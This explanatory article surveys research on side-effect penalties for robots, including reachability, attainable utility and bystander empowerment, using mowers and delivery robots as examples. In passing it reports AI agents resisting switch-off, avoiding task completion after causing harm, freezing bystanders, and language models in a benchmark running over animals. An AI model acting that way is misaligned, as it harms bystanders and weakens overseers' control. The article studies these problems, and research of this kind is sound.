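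With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability avoided the bad behaviour in all three tests. But for each penalty in each test, Krakovna and colleagues had tried eight weights, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that scored best on a measure of safe performance hidden from the robot. A mower manufacturer that tuned the weight this way would need to know how many animals its mowers injured at each setting.

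### A mower and one animal

An invented example shows what the penalty can do. A mower finds an animal in its path. Driving over it earns a reward of 1, and going round earns 0.9 because the detour takes time. The mower's model of the garden records whether the animal is alive or dead, so every arrangement of the lawn comes in two versions. Killing the animal puts half of all states out of reach, a deviation of 0.5. Cutting the grass adds 0.05 either way. The rewards are then

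driving over = 1 − 0.55λ

going round = 0.9 − 0.05λ

staying in the dock = 0

| λ | Driving over | Going round | Staying in the dock | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | Drive over |
| 0.1 | 0.945 | 0.895 | 0 | Drive over |
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 | Tie between driving over and going round |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0 | Go round |
| 18 | −8.9 | 0 | 0 | Tie between going round and staying |
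| 20 | −10 | −0.1 | 0 | Stay in the dock |

The mower goes round the hedgehog once λ exceeds 0.2, and mowing stays worthwhile until λ reaches 18. Any value in between protects the animal and still gets the lawn cut. The method is attractive because the designer doesn't have to write a rule about hedgehogs.

However, the penalty can protect the animal only if the animal is part of the state. If it isn't, its death changes nothing that the mower can compare with the baseline. Driving over the animal then earns 1 − 0.05λ and going round it earns 0.9 − 0.05λ, so driving over earns 0.1 more at every λ. The mowers in the Danish tests would have had this problem, because they detected no hedgehog before touching it.

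Partial detection doesn't always protect an animal. If the mower assigns a probability p that a dark lump on the grass is an animal, the expected deviation from driving over it falls to 0.5p, and the mower goes round it only when λ exceeds 0.2/p. For p below about 1.1%, this threshold is above 18, so any λ high enough to protect the animal also keeps the mower in its dock.

Counting states is also a poor way to value lives, because each death adds less to the penalty than the one before. If several animals are each recorded as alive or dead, the first death removes half of the original states, the second a quarter and the third an eighth. At λ = 1, a mower that had already killed three animals would drive over a fourth, because the penalty of 0.0625 is less than the 0.1 it would lose by taking a detour. Fright may not be penalized at all. If a cat wakes in alarm and later settles down, every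 state is still reachable, so with γ = 1 the deviation is zero.

### Whose options does the penalty protect?

*Conservative Agency* replaces the count of states with the robot's ability to pursue other goals. The method is called attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and the robot estimates how well it could achieve each of them. Its reward for an action a is

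reward = specified reward − λ × (sum over goals of |Q(a) − Q(nothing)|) / scale

where Q(a) is the total reward the robot could expect for a goal if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Q(nothing) is the same figure if it did nothing for one step. The scale keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. Gains count as well as losses, partly so that the robot has no incentive to escape being switched off.

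Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds. The robot had to avoid trapping a crate in a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person. A version that planned with a perfect model passed all five tests. A robot with no penalty bumped into the person.

That success doesn't mean AUP gives any weight to a person's welfare. Each auxiliary goal in the tests assigned a random reward to every possible state, including states that differed only in whether the person was still there. Removing the person put some of those states out of reach, which changed what the robot could achieve. A real mower couldn't list every state of a garden, and its designer might choose practical goals instead, such as reaching the dock or cutting the strip by the hedge. A hedgehog's death affects neither,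 so the penalty for it could be zero. If the live hedgehog had been in the way, its death would make those goals slightly easier to achieve.

A later experiment measured the robot's options separately from the person's safety. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, gave the robot a new objective after ten steps and measured how well it could pursue that objective from there. When the new objective explicitly penalized bumping into the person, a robot with AUP did far better than one without. Across 1,000 random objectives, it did better on only 49%, compared with 78% in the crate test. The researchers were unsure why the two tests differed. One possible reason is that the robot often doesn't need the person, whereas a trapped crate restricts where it can go.

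Penalizing a loss of empowerment has a similar gap. Empowerment is how much an agent's actions influence which future states come about. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a robot could replace the sushi on the belt with a vase, destroying the vase, and keep the same empowerment, because the number of options stays the same even though one of them is gone.

### Rewarding future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, treat possible future jobs in the same place as a reason for a robot to be cautious. A robot that breaks a vase, for example, can't put flowers in it later. Their method adds a reward for each possible future task the robot could still complete, with more for tasks it could complete quickly.

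On its own, this reward would encourage the robot to take the sushi from the diner, since some future task might involve sushi. The method therefore compares the robot with an imaginary one that has, since the start, followed a baseline policy such as doing nothing. If the real robot needs N steps to complete a future task and the imaginary one needs N′, the reward is based on γ^max(N, N′). The slower of the two determines the reward, so the robot gains nothing by preserving a task that would have become impossible anyway.

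The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per run. In the coin tests, the unwanted act was pushing a box to a spot where the robot could no longer move it.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase in the path | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not run |
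| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not run |
| Future tasks with baseline, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method worked perfectly until the three-coin test, where it ran out of memory. The neural network could handle that test but still allowed about one unwanted act per run, a third as many as without the extra reward.

The vase in the path is the closest of these tests to a cat asleep on a rug. The method protects the cat only because it treats every possible state as a goal, so some future task might involve a living cat. If a maker limited those tasks to jobs an owner might give a vacuum, the method would no longer protect the cat. The next section covers a different approach, which bases rewards on how well the cat itself fares.

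### A robot waiting on a curb ramp

The stepwise baseline performed best in several of these simulations, but it fails badly in the Pittsburgh case. Suppose a delivery robot is already waiting on a curb ramp when a wheelchair user starts to cross towards it. Waiting is the same as doing nothing, so the actual state matches the baseline. The penalty is therefore zero for every deviation measure and every λ, even while the robot keeps her in the road. Moving aside changes the state and may carry a penalty, which further favors staying.

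Comparing the simulated futures described earlier could reveal the problem before the robot drives onto the ramp, if its model predicts that she will arrive. In one future the robot drives onto the ramp and stays there, and in the other it stops short. But this comparison penalizes a robot that would cross the ramp in two seconds as heavily as one that would wait there for a whole traffic light, because both simulations assume the robot takes no further action. Lindner and colleagues describe the same flaw with a robot that jumps, where the simulation leaves out its planned landing. Once the robot is on the ramp, the penalty has already been applied, and leaving early does not reduce it.

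Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise penalty applies when the door opens, whether or not the robot closes it afterwards. They recommend instead comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing since the start of the task. If the delivery robot had never left its depot, the ramp would be clear, so the robot would be penalized for as long as it blocked the ramp.

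This works only if the task starts early enough. If the software treats each crossing as a new task, the robot might already be on the ramp when the task begins. A stricter baseline, which Lindner and colleagues attribute to Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, is a world in which nobody deployed the robot.

Even that baseline needs a suitable deviation measure. If a wheelchair user waits in traffic for 20 seconds and then gets past the robot, the delay is reversible, so relative reachability with γ = 1 would penalize the robot only if a car hit her. AUP would penalize the delay only if it affected the robot's ability to achieve its auxiliary goals. A penalty could protect her reliably only if it were based on her ability to get off the road.

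### When doing nothing is dangerous

Doing nothing is usually safe for a robot vacuum, but a car that did nothing on a motorway would crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a robot driving on a winding road would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would also spill in the crash if it did nothing. The West Hollywood collision shows the same problem at walking speed. If a full stop is the baseline, the robot's halt in front of the scooter has no measured impact.

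Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could write a safe policy to serve as the baseline, though this takes time and isn't always possible. For a delivery robot, this policy might be to move steadily to one edge of the pavement. The 2020 paper on future tasks instead defines the baseline as what happens by default, whether or not that is safe, so harms that would have happened anyway don't count as the robot's side effects. That makes sense for the sushi, which the diner was going to eat, but less sense for a robot in the middle of a pavement, where the default harm exists only because the robot is there.

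### When the robot should undo its effects

A household robot that goes through a garden gate should close it so that the dog can't get out. But if it has delivered a parcel, it shouldn't take the parcel back to restore the doorstep. The inaction baseline encourages the robot to do both, and using the stepwise baseline instead removes both incentives.

In one proposal, Krakovna and colleagues keep the inaction baseline and also reward every state in which the task is complete, so that the robot would lose more reward by undoing the task than it would avoid in penalties. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to do this may also be large enough to make the robot ignore harms that come after completion. It could also give the robot a reason to resist being switched off. Some tasks, such as mowing a lawn that keeps growing, also have no clear end.

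One proposed alternative is to use a map of cause and effect. The robot could undo things it did on the way to its goal, such as opening a gate, but not the consequences of reaching the goal. This proposal covers tasks with a definite goal state and leaves other tasks as an open problem.

### Places where everything reacts

When a delivery robot moves along a busy pavement, people step aside, a pigeon takes off and a dog pulls on its lead. Within a minute, almost everyone is somewhere they wouldn't otherwise have been. If the penalty counts all those differences, a high λ stops the robot from moving, and a low λ may fail to prevent a serious injury.

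A designer can use a coarser description of the surroundings that omits people's exact positions, but this risks losing details that matter to bystanders, such as a gap too narrow for a wheelchair. Lindner and colleagues also discuss comparing probabilities instead of single futures. Pedestrians' positions vary a lot from day to day whatever the robot does, so a robot that shifted them slightly would hardly change the probabilities, while one that often knocked people over would make injuries clearly more likely. In 2021 they knew of no working method based on this idea.

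A measure of how much has changed doesn't show whether the change is bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It might choose a process that emits a little poison over one that emits a lot of oxygen. A mower would make the same mistake if it treated cut grass and a dead newt as comparable changes. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from people. That would help the newt only if someone considered newts when setting the weights. Penalizing impact was supposed to avoid the need to list everything that could be harmed.

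### How large should λ be?

A common way to tune λ is to start with a value so high that the robot does nothing, then lower it until the robot is useful. Turner and colleagues' 2019 results suggest that this can work, but Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range may be narrow enough to miss. In the mower example, suppose the animal is a small part of a detailed model and its death produces a deviation of 0.01 instead of 0.5. The mower then goes round the animal only when λ is above 10, and mowing still stops being worthwhile at 18. A designer who tries 50 and then 5 skips this range, and the mower goes from never leaving its dock to driving over the animal.

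In experiments with SafeLife, a game with grids of living and dead cells that evolve by simple rules, the trade-off varied between tasks. In the original benchmark, *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a simple impact penalty almost always reduced performance, and no single λ was clearly best. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested AUP with a single auxiliary goal, which came from a neural network that compressed each view of the game into one number. The paper measured side effects as damage to patterns of green cells, which did not affect the task reward.

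In the most changeable task, AUP earned 111% of the reward of an agent without a penalty and caused 39% of its side effects. In another task, it removed only a quarter of the side effects. A simple penalty for differences from the starting state did better than AUP on side effects in two of the static tasks, but in the changeable task, which is more like a garden, the agent usually earned no reward with it. When Turner and colleagues raised AUP's final penalty weight λ from 0.1 to 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. AUP also didn't prevent harmful mistakes during training, so a mower that learned this way on a real lawn could injure animals before it learned to avoid them.

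The 2022 paper on side effect regularization derives a weight for preserving the robot's options. If the robot has a probability p of learning its true objective at each step, the weight should be p/(1 − p), or about 0.01 when p is 1%. This explains why a robot should keep its options open while its designer may still correct it. But it also makes the animal's protection depend on the designer's plans. If nobody will ever correct a mower, p and the weight are both zero. A later section covers another interpretation, which treats the weight λ as the penalty for breaking a constraint.

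### Adjusting λ while the robot works

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, published a method in May 2026 that adjusts λ after every action:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action caused harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η sets the size of each adjustment to λ. Harm raises λ, and every safe action lowers it a little. Under certain conditions, the long-run rate of harm is guaranteed not to exceed α, even if the surroundings change unpredictably. One condition is that doing nothing causes no harm, which would not hold for the robot on the curb ramp.

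AUP compares only how well the robot could achieve its auxiliary goals, whereas this method can compare any set of scores for an action with the scores for doing nothing. Those scores could include a camera system's estimate of the danger to an animal.

Overman and Bayati compared their method with AUP at a fixed λ in a simulation. An agent crossed a grid of 120 squares inhabited by eight species, and moving onto an occupied square harmed the animals there. Animals were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. The auxiliary goals were to avoid harming each species, so the animals were represented from the start.

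In the 70-step summer example, the adaptive agent harmed 61 animals and the fixed one 88. In winter, the adaptive agent harmed 55 and the fixed one 19, because the adaptive agent had become less cautious and visited 36 squares instead of 19. Overman and Bayati consider this the right trade-off, since each move in winter put fewer animals at risk and the extra exploration earned more reward. Across both examples, though, the adaptive agent harmed 116 animals and the fixed one 107. In longer runs where both agents caused harm in about 22.5% of steps, the adaptive agent earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for the fixed one, and its rate of harm varied much less between runs.

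In the mower example, the method would keep causing as much harm as it is allowed. Suppose α is 1%, η is 0.1 and λ starts at 1, high enough to protect the animal. Each safe encounter lowers λ by 0.001. After about 800 of them, λ reaches 0.2 and the mower starts driving over animals again. One death raises λ by 0.099, which protects roughly the next 100 animals. Over time, the mower kills about one in every hundred animals it meets, which is the rate the designer specified.

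The mower also has to detect when it has harmed something. If it can't detect a hedgehog under its deck, it records a death as a safe encounter and lowers λ. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that accurate reports of harm are often scarce. They also acknowledge that the method isn't well suited to very rare catastrophes, and no α above zero is acceptable when the harm is a mower injuring a child's hand.

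### Has anyone tested this on a consumer robot?

No published study appears to have tested a penalty for deviation from a baseline on a robot vacuum, mower or delivery robot. The closest physical experiment used two TurtleBots, which are small wheeled research robots. In *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024) had the TurtleBots act out a task in which underwater robots collect chemical samples near coral. One robot alone would do little or no damage, but several carrying samples close to the coral could harm it.

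The software calculated a penalty for the robots' combined behaviour and divided it among them according to how much each could have reduced the harm. The share of harmful states the robots encountered fell from 40.33% to 10.33%. The layout made it impossible to avoid every harmful state.

The experiment shows that a side-effect penalty can change what physical robots do, but the researchers had already specified which side effects counted. The penalty would not have protected a hedgehog they had left out. The method also reduces side effects only as far as the task allows, so if the designer permitted no loss of task reward, the mower in the example would never give up 0.1 of that reward to go round the animal.

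The same approach could help with fleets, where a penalty on each robot's separate impact might miss problems that the robots cause together. In one of Rustagi and Saisubramanian's simulations, warehouse robots carrying large shelves got in people's way when several used a narrow corridor at once, much as a group of Coco's robots blocked a pavement in Chicago.

People could also supply the missing knowledge. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a robot, tested in simulation, that learns a penalty for side effects by choosing both the situations to ask people about and the form of each question. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a robot could treat a large predicted impact as a signal to ask for help instead of as a fixed penalty. A mower that found something unfamiliar on the lawn at night could stop and send its owner a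 photograph. Waiting until morning for an answer would only leave the grass longer.

Computing power is one obstacle to using the exact methods in products. Relative reachability compares all pairs of states, and a lawn divided into 400 squares, each cut or uncut, has 2⁴⁰⁰ states (about 10¹²⁰) even without animals. The exact method also needs a simulator to predict what would happen if the robot did nothing. Approximations like those in SafeLife avoid listing every state, but a mower would still need to recognize a hedgehog and predict what the blades would do to it. A mower that could do both would already have enough information to follow a much simpler rule and stop for the hedgehog.

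## Can a robot take the bystander's own interests into account?

Relative reachability and AUP both measure what the robot can still do. But a robot that blocks a curb ramp should be judged by how the wheelchair user fares, or by what she can still do. Researchers have put measures of other people's welfare and of their options into a robot's reward.

### Adding other people's returns to the reward

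Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues use value functions, which give the total future reward someone can expect from a given state. In their basic method, the robot finishes its task, and then others act in whatever surroundings it has left. The robot's reward is unchanged until its last step, when it becomes

reward = α₁ × (robot's own reward) + γ × α₂ × F

F summarizes how well the others can expect to do from the final state, and γ discounts later rewards. The caring coefficients, α₁ and α₂, set how much weight the robot gives to its own reward and to the others' returns, respectively. The designer has to supply a list of possible value functions with a probability for each, but doesn't have to know who will come next.

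In another version, the robot and the others act at the same time, and the robot's reward includes a weighted share of the others' rewards at every step. Suppose a delivery robot meets a pedestrian at a narrow gap. Giving way costs the robot 5 seconds, and refusing costs the pedestrian 20. If each second counts as a loss of 1, the robot's rewards are

giving way = −5α₁

refusing = −20α₂

The robot lets the pedestrian pass even if it weights its own time (α₁) more heavily than hers (α₂), as long as α₁ is less than four times α₂.

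A robot can seldom identify exactly whom it has met. Suppose that nine pedestrians in ten could step around the robot in 2 seconds, while the tenth uses a wheelchair and would need a detour of 60 seconds. If F is the average over these possibilities, refusing to give way delays the pedestrian by 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 60 = 7.8 seconds, so with α₁ = 1 the robot gives way only when α₂ exceeds 0.64. If F is the worst case, the delay is 60 seconds, and the robot gives way when α₂ exceeds 0.083. Using the worst case protects the wheelchair user at a much lower α₂, but it also makes the robot stop for many people who could easily have walked around it.

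A no-harm version evaluates each value function in the starting and final states and uses the lower value. The robot loses reward for leaving others worse off than they were at the start, but gains none for leaving them better off. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that it could still harm someone and then do just enough good to make up for it.

In the paper's example, several agents want to play with a doll in turn. Under the average version, the first agent leaves the doll closer to most of the others. Under the worst-case version, the first agent shortens the walk for whoever is furthest away. Under the no-harm version, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make one agent worse off.

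### What the weights changed in simulation

The main experiments took place in a grid world where two agents each had to make a box. Both needed wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory. Each step carried a penalty of 1, and the second agent received a penalty of 100 if it never got the key. The table gives the results when both acted at the same time and α₁ was 1.

| Weight on the second agent (α₂) | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
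|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

At the lowest weights on the second agent's interests, the first agent left with the key. Returning it lost the first agent 1 point and saved the second agent 90, so the first agent returned it once the weight was just above 1/90. Above a weight of 1, the first agent also let the second go first, which transferred 8 points to the second agent.

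Nearly all the benefit therefore came from a very small weight. The same would apply to a delivery robot that can wait beside a curb ramp instead of on it. Since moving takes almost no effort, the robot would keep the ramp clear even if its designer gave wheelchair users only a very small positive weight.

Giving one bystander's interests a high weight can burden someone else. In another example, three agents walk to an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 whenever anyone walks through it. With a weight of 1 on the owner, the robot goes around. With a weight of 10, it also builds a fence, which forces the third agent to take the longer path. The fence carries a penalty of 50, but keeping one more walker out now counts for 10 × 20 = 200. A robot that protected one bystander this strongly on a real pavement could obstruct another.

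Another flaw in the basic method is that it rewards or penalizes the robot for its effect on others only when the robot finishes, so a robot that has done harm may do better by never finishing. A mower that had hit an animal might get more reward by staying out on the lawn. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy always finishes if every step is penalized, later rewards count in full and finishing is always possible, but many real tasks don't meet those conditions. The method also assumes that others act only after the robot finishes, which fits a vacuum that runs while the owner is out but not one that runs around a sleeping cat.

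### Swapping places with the cat

Empathic Q-learning does without a list of other people's value functions. It is the method that Bussmann and colleagues used in their simulation of a robot and a cat, and it estimates the cat's interests from the robot's own rewards. After each action, the software constructs an imaginary state in which the robot and the cat have changed places. It then estimates how much reward the robot could expect from there:

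value of an action = β × (robot's own value) + (1 − β) × (robot's value in the cat's place)

The number β is called selfishness. At β = 1, the robot learns in the ordinary way. At lower values, a robot that has learned to avoid collisions that hurt it also avoids collisions that would hurt the cat. These robots learned more slowly than selfish ones, but they eventually found ways to survive without harming the cat.

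In a second simulation, a robot and a person collected nine batteries. The first battery was worth 1 to whoever took it, the second 0.9, the third 0.8 and so on. The rewards were most equal when the robot's selfishness was 0.5. At a selfishness of 1, the robot took many of the batteries, and at 0.25 it took fewer than the person, who was moving at random.

Swapping places worked partly because the robot and the cat could harm each other in the same way, but a hedgehog can't harm a mower. If a mower's software put the mower in the hedgehog's place, it would estimate how much grass the mower could cut from there, so it would count long grass as good for the hedgehog even with another mower approaching. Bussmann and colleagues similarly point out that a robot may be rewarded for plugging itself into a wall, while a cat would not be. They suggest that physical harm may carry over between many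 kinds of agent while rewards tied to a task should not, but their software doesn't learn the difference.

The simulation also made the swap easier than it would be in a home. Programmers wrote the swap rule by hand, the software could locate the cat even when the robot couldn't see it, and there was only one cat.

*EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption that the other agent wants the same things as the robot. A neural network alters the scene the other agent sees until the robot would act in it as the other agent did. If the robot collects green pellets and the other agent collects red ones, the network learns to swap the colours. The robot then values the altered scene by its own standards. In games where harming the other agent earned a reward, robots trained this way harmed it less often than selfish robots did.

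This is more flexible, but both agents must have the same possible actions and similar reasons for taking them. The robot also needs a record of what the other agent did in each state, and a separate network for each agent it models. A vacuum and a cat have few actions in common, and a vacuum has no equivalent of being startled awake.

### When helping a user disempowers a bystander

A robot could try to preserve bystanders' control over what happens to them instead of estimating what they want. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed that a robot protect its human partner by maintaining the partner's empowerment. The robot wouldn't need to understand human language or conventions. Most work on this idea considers one robot and one person, but a delivery robot serves a customer while meeting many other people.

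Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied what happens to a third party when a robot assists someone else. They measure empowerment as the mutual information between a person's actions and the state a few steps later, meaning how much knowing the actions helps to predict the state. For example, a wheelchair user in the road might be able to stay put, go left, go right or take the ramp. If each action is equally likely and leads to a different place, her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If a robot blocks the ramp, trying to take it leaves her in the same place as staying put, and her empowerment falls to 1.5 bits.

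Bystander disempowerment is then

D = (bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant) − (bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant)

with each term added up over the whole run. If D is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. In the experiments, the reference assistant acted at random.

Their main theorem concerns actions that help the user at the bystander's expense. Suppose the trained assistant takes such actions more often than the reference assistant does, and the bystander loses at least a certain amount each time. If the total loss from the extra actions is greater than anything the bystander could gain from the rest of the assistant's behaviour, the bystander ends up disempowered. The proof is little more than addition, but it shows that the disempowerment comes from how often the assistant takes these actions, which a narrow pavement makes possible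 but not inevitable.

Yang and colleagues tested this in 400 randomly generated layouts, each a 5-by-5 grid with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander walked to goals that reappeared elsewhere once reached. The assistant was trained either to increase the user's empowerment or to help the user reach a goal the assistant had inferred. The table shows the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander, with 100 layouts in each row.

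| What the assistant could do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives gave significantly different results only in the last two rows, where the assistant was most capable. In the last row, the assistant trained on the user's goal repeatedly froze the bystander when the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues suspect it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The assistant trained on the user's empowerment already expected random movement from the bystander and had less reason to stop it.

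These percentages can't be used to estimate how often delivery robots obstruct people, because the grids were small and crowded and the generator began by boxing the user in. They also depend on the baseline, which was an assistant that acts at random. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant left the box in place. This counted as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box, even though the bystander would have been just as trapped with no assistant.

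### The assistant that parked on the bystander's goal

In one layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them pushed some towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. The bystander kept trying to reach the goal and failed. This happened only when the assistant was trained on the user's empowerment. An assistant trained on the user's goal had more reason to keep moving.

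The robot on the Pittsburgh curb ramp also occupied the one place someone else needed, but it was waiting to cross and would have left eventually, while the assistant stayed until the end.

When a robot temporarily blocks a ramp that a wheelchair user needs, relative reachability can miss the blockage. Empowerment can register it, because her own actions can't get her up the ramp while the robot is there.

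However, this measure of her options doesn't reflect how much the ramp matters. In the four-way example, blocking the route to the left would also reduce it by half a bit, even if she had no reason to go left. Looking further ahead would help, because the ramp leads to many more places along the pavement, but Yang and colleagues looked only three steps ahead. The measure also leaves out traffic unless the model predicts that a car could end all her options.

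*Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies the idea to robots moving among pedestrians. Its method computes each person's empowerment from a map of the occupied space around them and rewards the robot for preserving that empowerment. A robot rewarded for its own empowerment would tend to push people away.

### Counting the user and the bystander together

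The obvious remedy is to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in a separate set of 110 layouts, where people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant trained only on the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Maximizing the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander's reward rose significantly overall, but the user's fell significantly.

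A customer might accept a slightly later meal if the robot kept pavements clear, but the company that sells the robot has a reason to give bystanders' interests less weight. Yang and colleagues gave both people equal weight and say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritize. Their method also requires information about what actions each bystander can take, which becomes less realistic as the pavement gets more crowded.

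Adding up empowerment also allows a large gain for one person to outweigh a serious loss for another. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a different formula from a list of fairness conditions:

P = −log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−ξI))

In the formula, I is one person's power in bits, based on how many possible goals that person could attain and how reliably. The number ξ controls how strongly the formula favours people with little power. If ξ = 1 and two people have 4 bits and 1 bit, an extra bit raises P by 0.85 if it goes to the weaker person and by 0.08 if it goes to the stronger one. A robot using this formula would give way more readily to someone with few ways around it than to someone with many.

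The formula covers only humans, so a hedgehog gets no weight. If a designer added one and counted its few attainable goals in the same way, the formula would treat it as an extremely powerless person and might give it more weight than anyone on the pavement. The designer has to decide who to include before using the formula to assess fairness.

### Who supplies a hedgehog's value function?

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest obtaining realistic value functions through observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but don't explain how. For a pedestrian, a designer can start with lost time and the risk of injury, then ask people whether that is right. A designer can't ask a hedgehog, and crowdsourcing would only collect people's opinions about hedgehogs.

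Observing a bystander's behaviour is a more promising way to learn its interests. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would explain observed behaviour. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) describes a way to recover an animal's changing rewards from its movements, and applies the wider method this belongs to to real mice, both in mazes and moving freely.

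But the usual form of this reasoning depends on the animal acting in its own interest, and a hedgehog that curls up in front of a mower is not doing so. Software that inferred the hedgehog's preferences from this behaviour could wrongly classify it as content to stay there.

The same behaviour is also consistent with many different rewards. Senadeera and colleagues compared two similar games with different layouts, each with a button that the other agent couldn't press. They found that an earlier method inferred a strong positive value for the button in one game and a slightly negative value in the other.

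Even a perfect account of what an animal prefers would not show how much its interests matter compared with others'. *Modeling Human Behavior Part I* (2022) notes that rescaling a reward function linearly gives an equivalent policy. If every reward a hedgehog receives were multiplied by 1,000, it would still make the same choices. Observation can therefore show that a hedgehog prefers the hedge to the open lawn, but not how its death compares with 5 seconds of a mower's time. The worst-case version has the same problem, because it picks the lowest number, and which number is lowest depends on how each set of rewards is scaled.

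A designer could write a rough value function by hand, with a large loss for death, a smaller one for injury and the smallest for being disturbed. That would probably protect hedgehogs well enough, but only if someone had thought to include them, which is also true of a weighted impact penalty.

### Pain and fear

A robot that preserves an animal's empowerment does not seem to need to know what the animal wants. A dead hedgehog has no empowerment, one shut in a shed has little, and one slowed by an injury has less than it had before, so the robot would have reason to avoid all three outcomes.

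A robot that only tries to preserve a bystander's options might ignore a painful cut that heals without affecting movement, or a cat's daily fright at a vacuum. Preserving options can also conflict with protection. A stair gate reduces a toddler's empowerment in the short term, so a robot that looked no further ahead would have a reason to open it.

A value function could include pain and fear if someone could measure them. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, a review of research on animal experience, warns that an animal's immediate reaction doesn't by itself show what the animal feels. The dog that froze and then followed a small robot illustrates this difficulty. The review recommends reporting confidence in an interpretation separately from the seriousness of the welfare concern. A robot designer could do the same by recording, for example, a 30% chance that the cat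 is badly frightened. An average alone wouldn't distinguish this from certain but mild unease.

The review also points out that short, severe experiences can seriously harm welfare, as can milder ones that persist or recur. A reward based only on the final state, as in the basic considerate method, would miss an animal's terror if the animal had recovered by the time the robot finished.

### Who sets the weights?

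Philosophers disagree about how to compare animals with one another, let alone with people. *Animal Harms and Food Production* describes one common approach, which ranks animals by their capacity for welfare, or how well or badly their lives can go. On this view, one whale might count for as much as many mice, and some animals may be so unlikely to have any welfare that they can be left out. *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* cites a more basic objection from Harnad, who denies that one individual's pleasure can be traded against another's agony. If he is right, adding up welfare across individuals is meaningless, whatever caring coefficients are used to weight them.

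For people, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* giving larger weights to those who would fare worst, or combining a group's values by a vote. Animals would depend on human voters to represent them. A designer can also give an animal's options a negative weight. In the paper's example, a deer eats the vegetables in a garden, and a robot that weights the deer's options negatively might build a fence to keep it out.

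A manufacturer may let a general-purpose AI model decide how much weight to give a bystander's interests. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models in this role, each running a pair of simulated tractors that had to bring in a corn harvest. When an animal blocked the route, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or swerve, which usually took 2 units of fuel. The tractors had ample fuel to avoid every animal.

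When the briefing listed acting morally among the scored criteria, the models drove over the animal in between 0.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) and 98.8% (GPT-4o mini) of encounters. All nine almost always avoided rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they understood the controls. Without the references to morality, the rate rose above 84% for all six reasoning models that could be compared, five of which had been below 6%. A smaller change, removing four lines about how the tractor worked, cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from 39% to about 4%.

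In the game, all nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, and boars more often than pigs. Brazilek and colleagues think this is partly because farm animals are worth money, though the models may also have treated some wild species as pests. Either way of reasoning would be bad for a hedgehog, which has no owner. The game shows that a few lines of text can determine how much weight a model gives an animal's life, but not what the models would do with a real tractor.

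The weight a designer gives an animal's interests matters less when protecting the animal takes little time. Suppose a mower needs 10 seconds to go around a lump that has a 1% chance of being a hedgehog it would kill. The detour is worthwhile if the designer values a hedgehog's life at more than 1,000 seconds of mowing, or about 17 minutes. People who disagree widely about animals could agree on that. They would have more trouble agreeing about beetles if 1,000 of them lay in the mower's path, because avoiding them at 10 seconds each would add nearly three hours.

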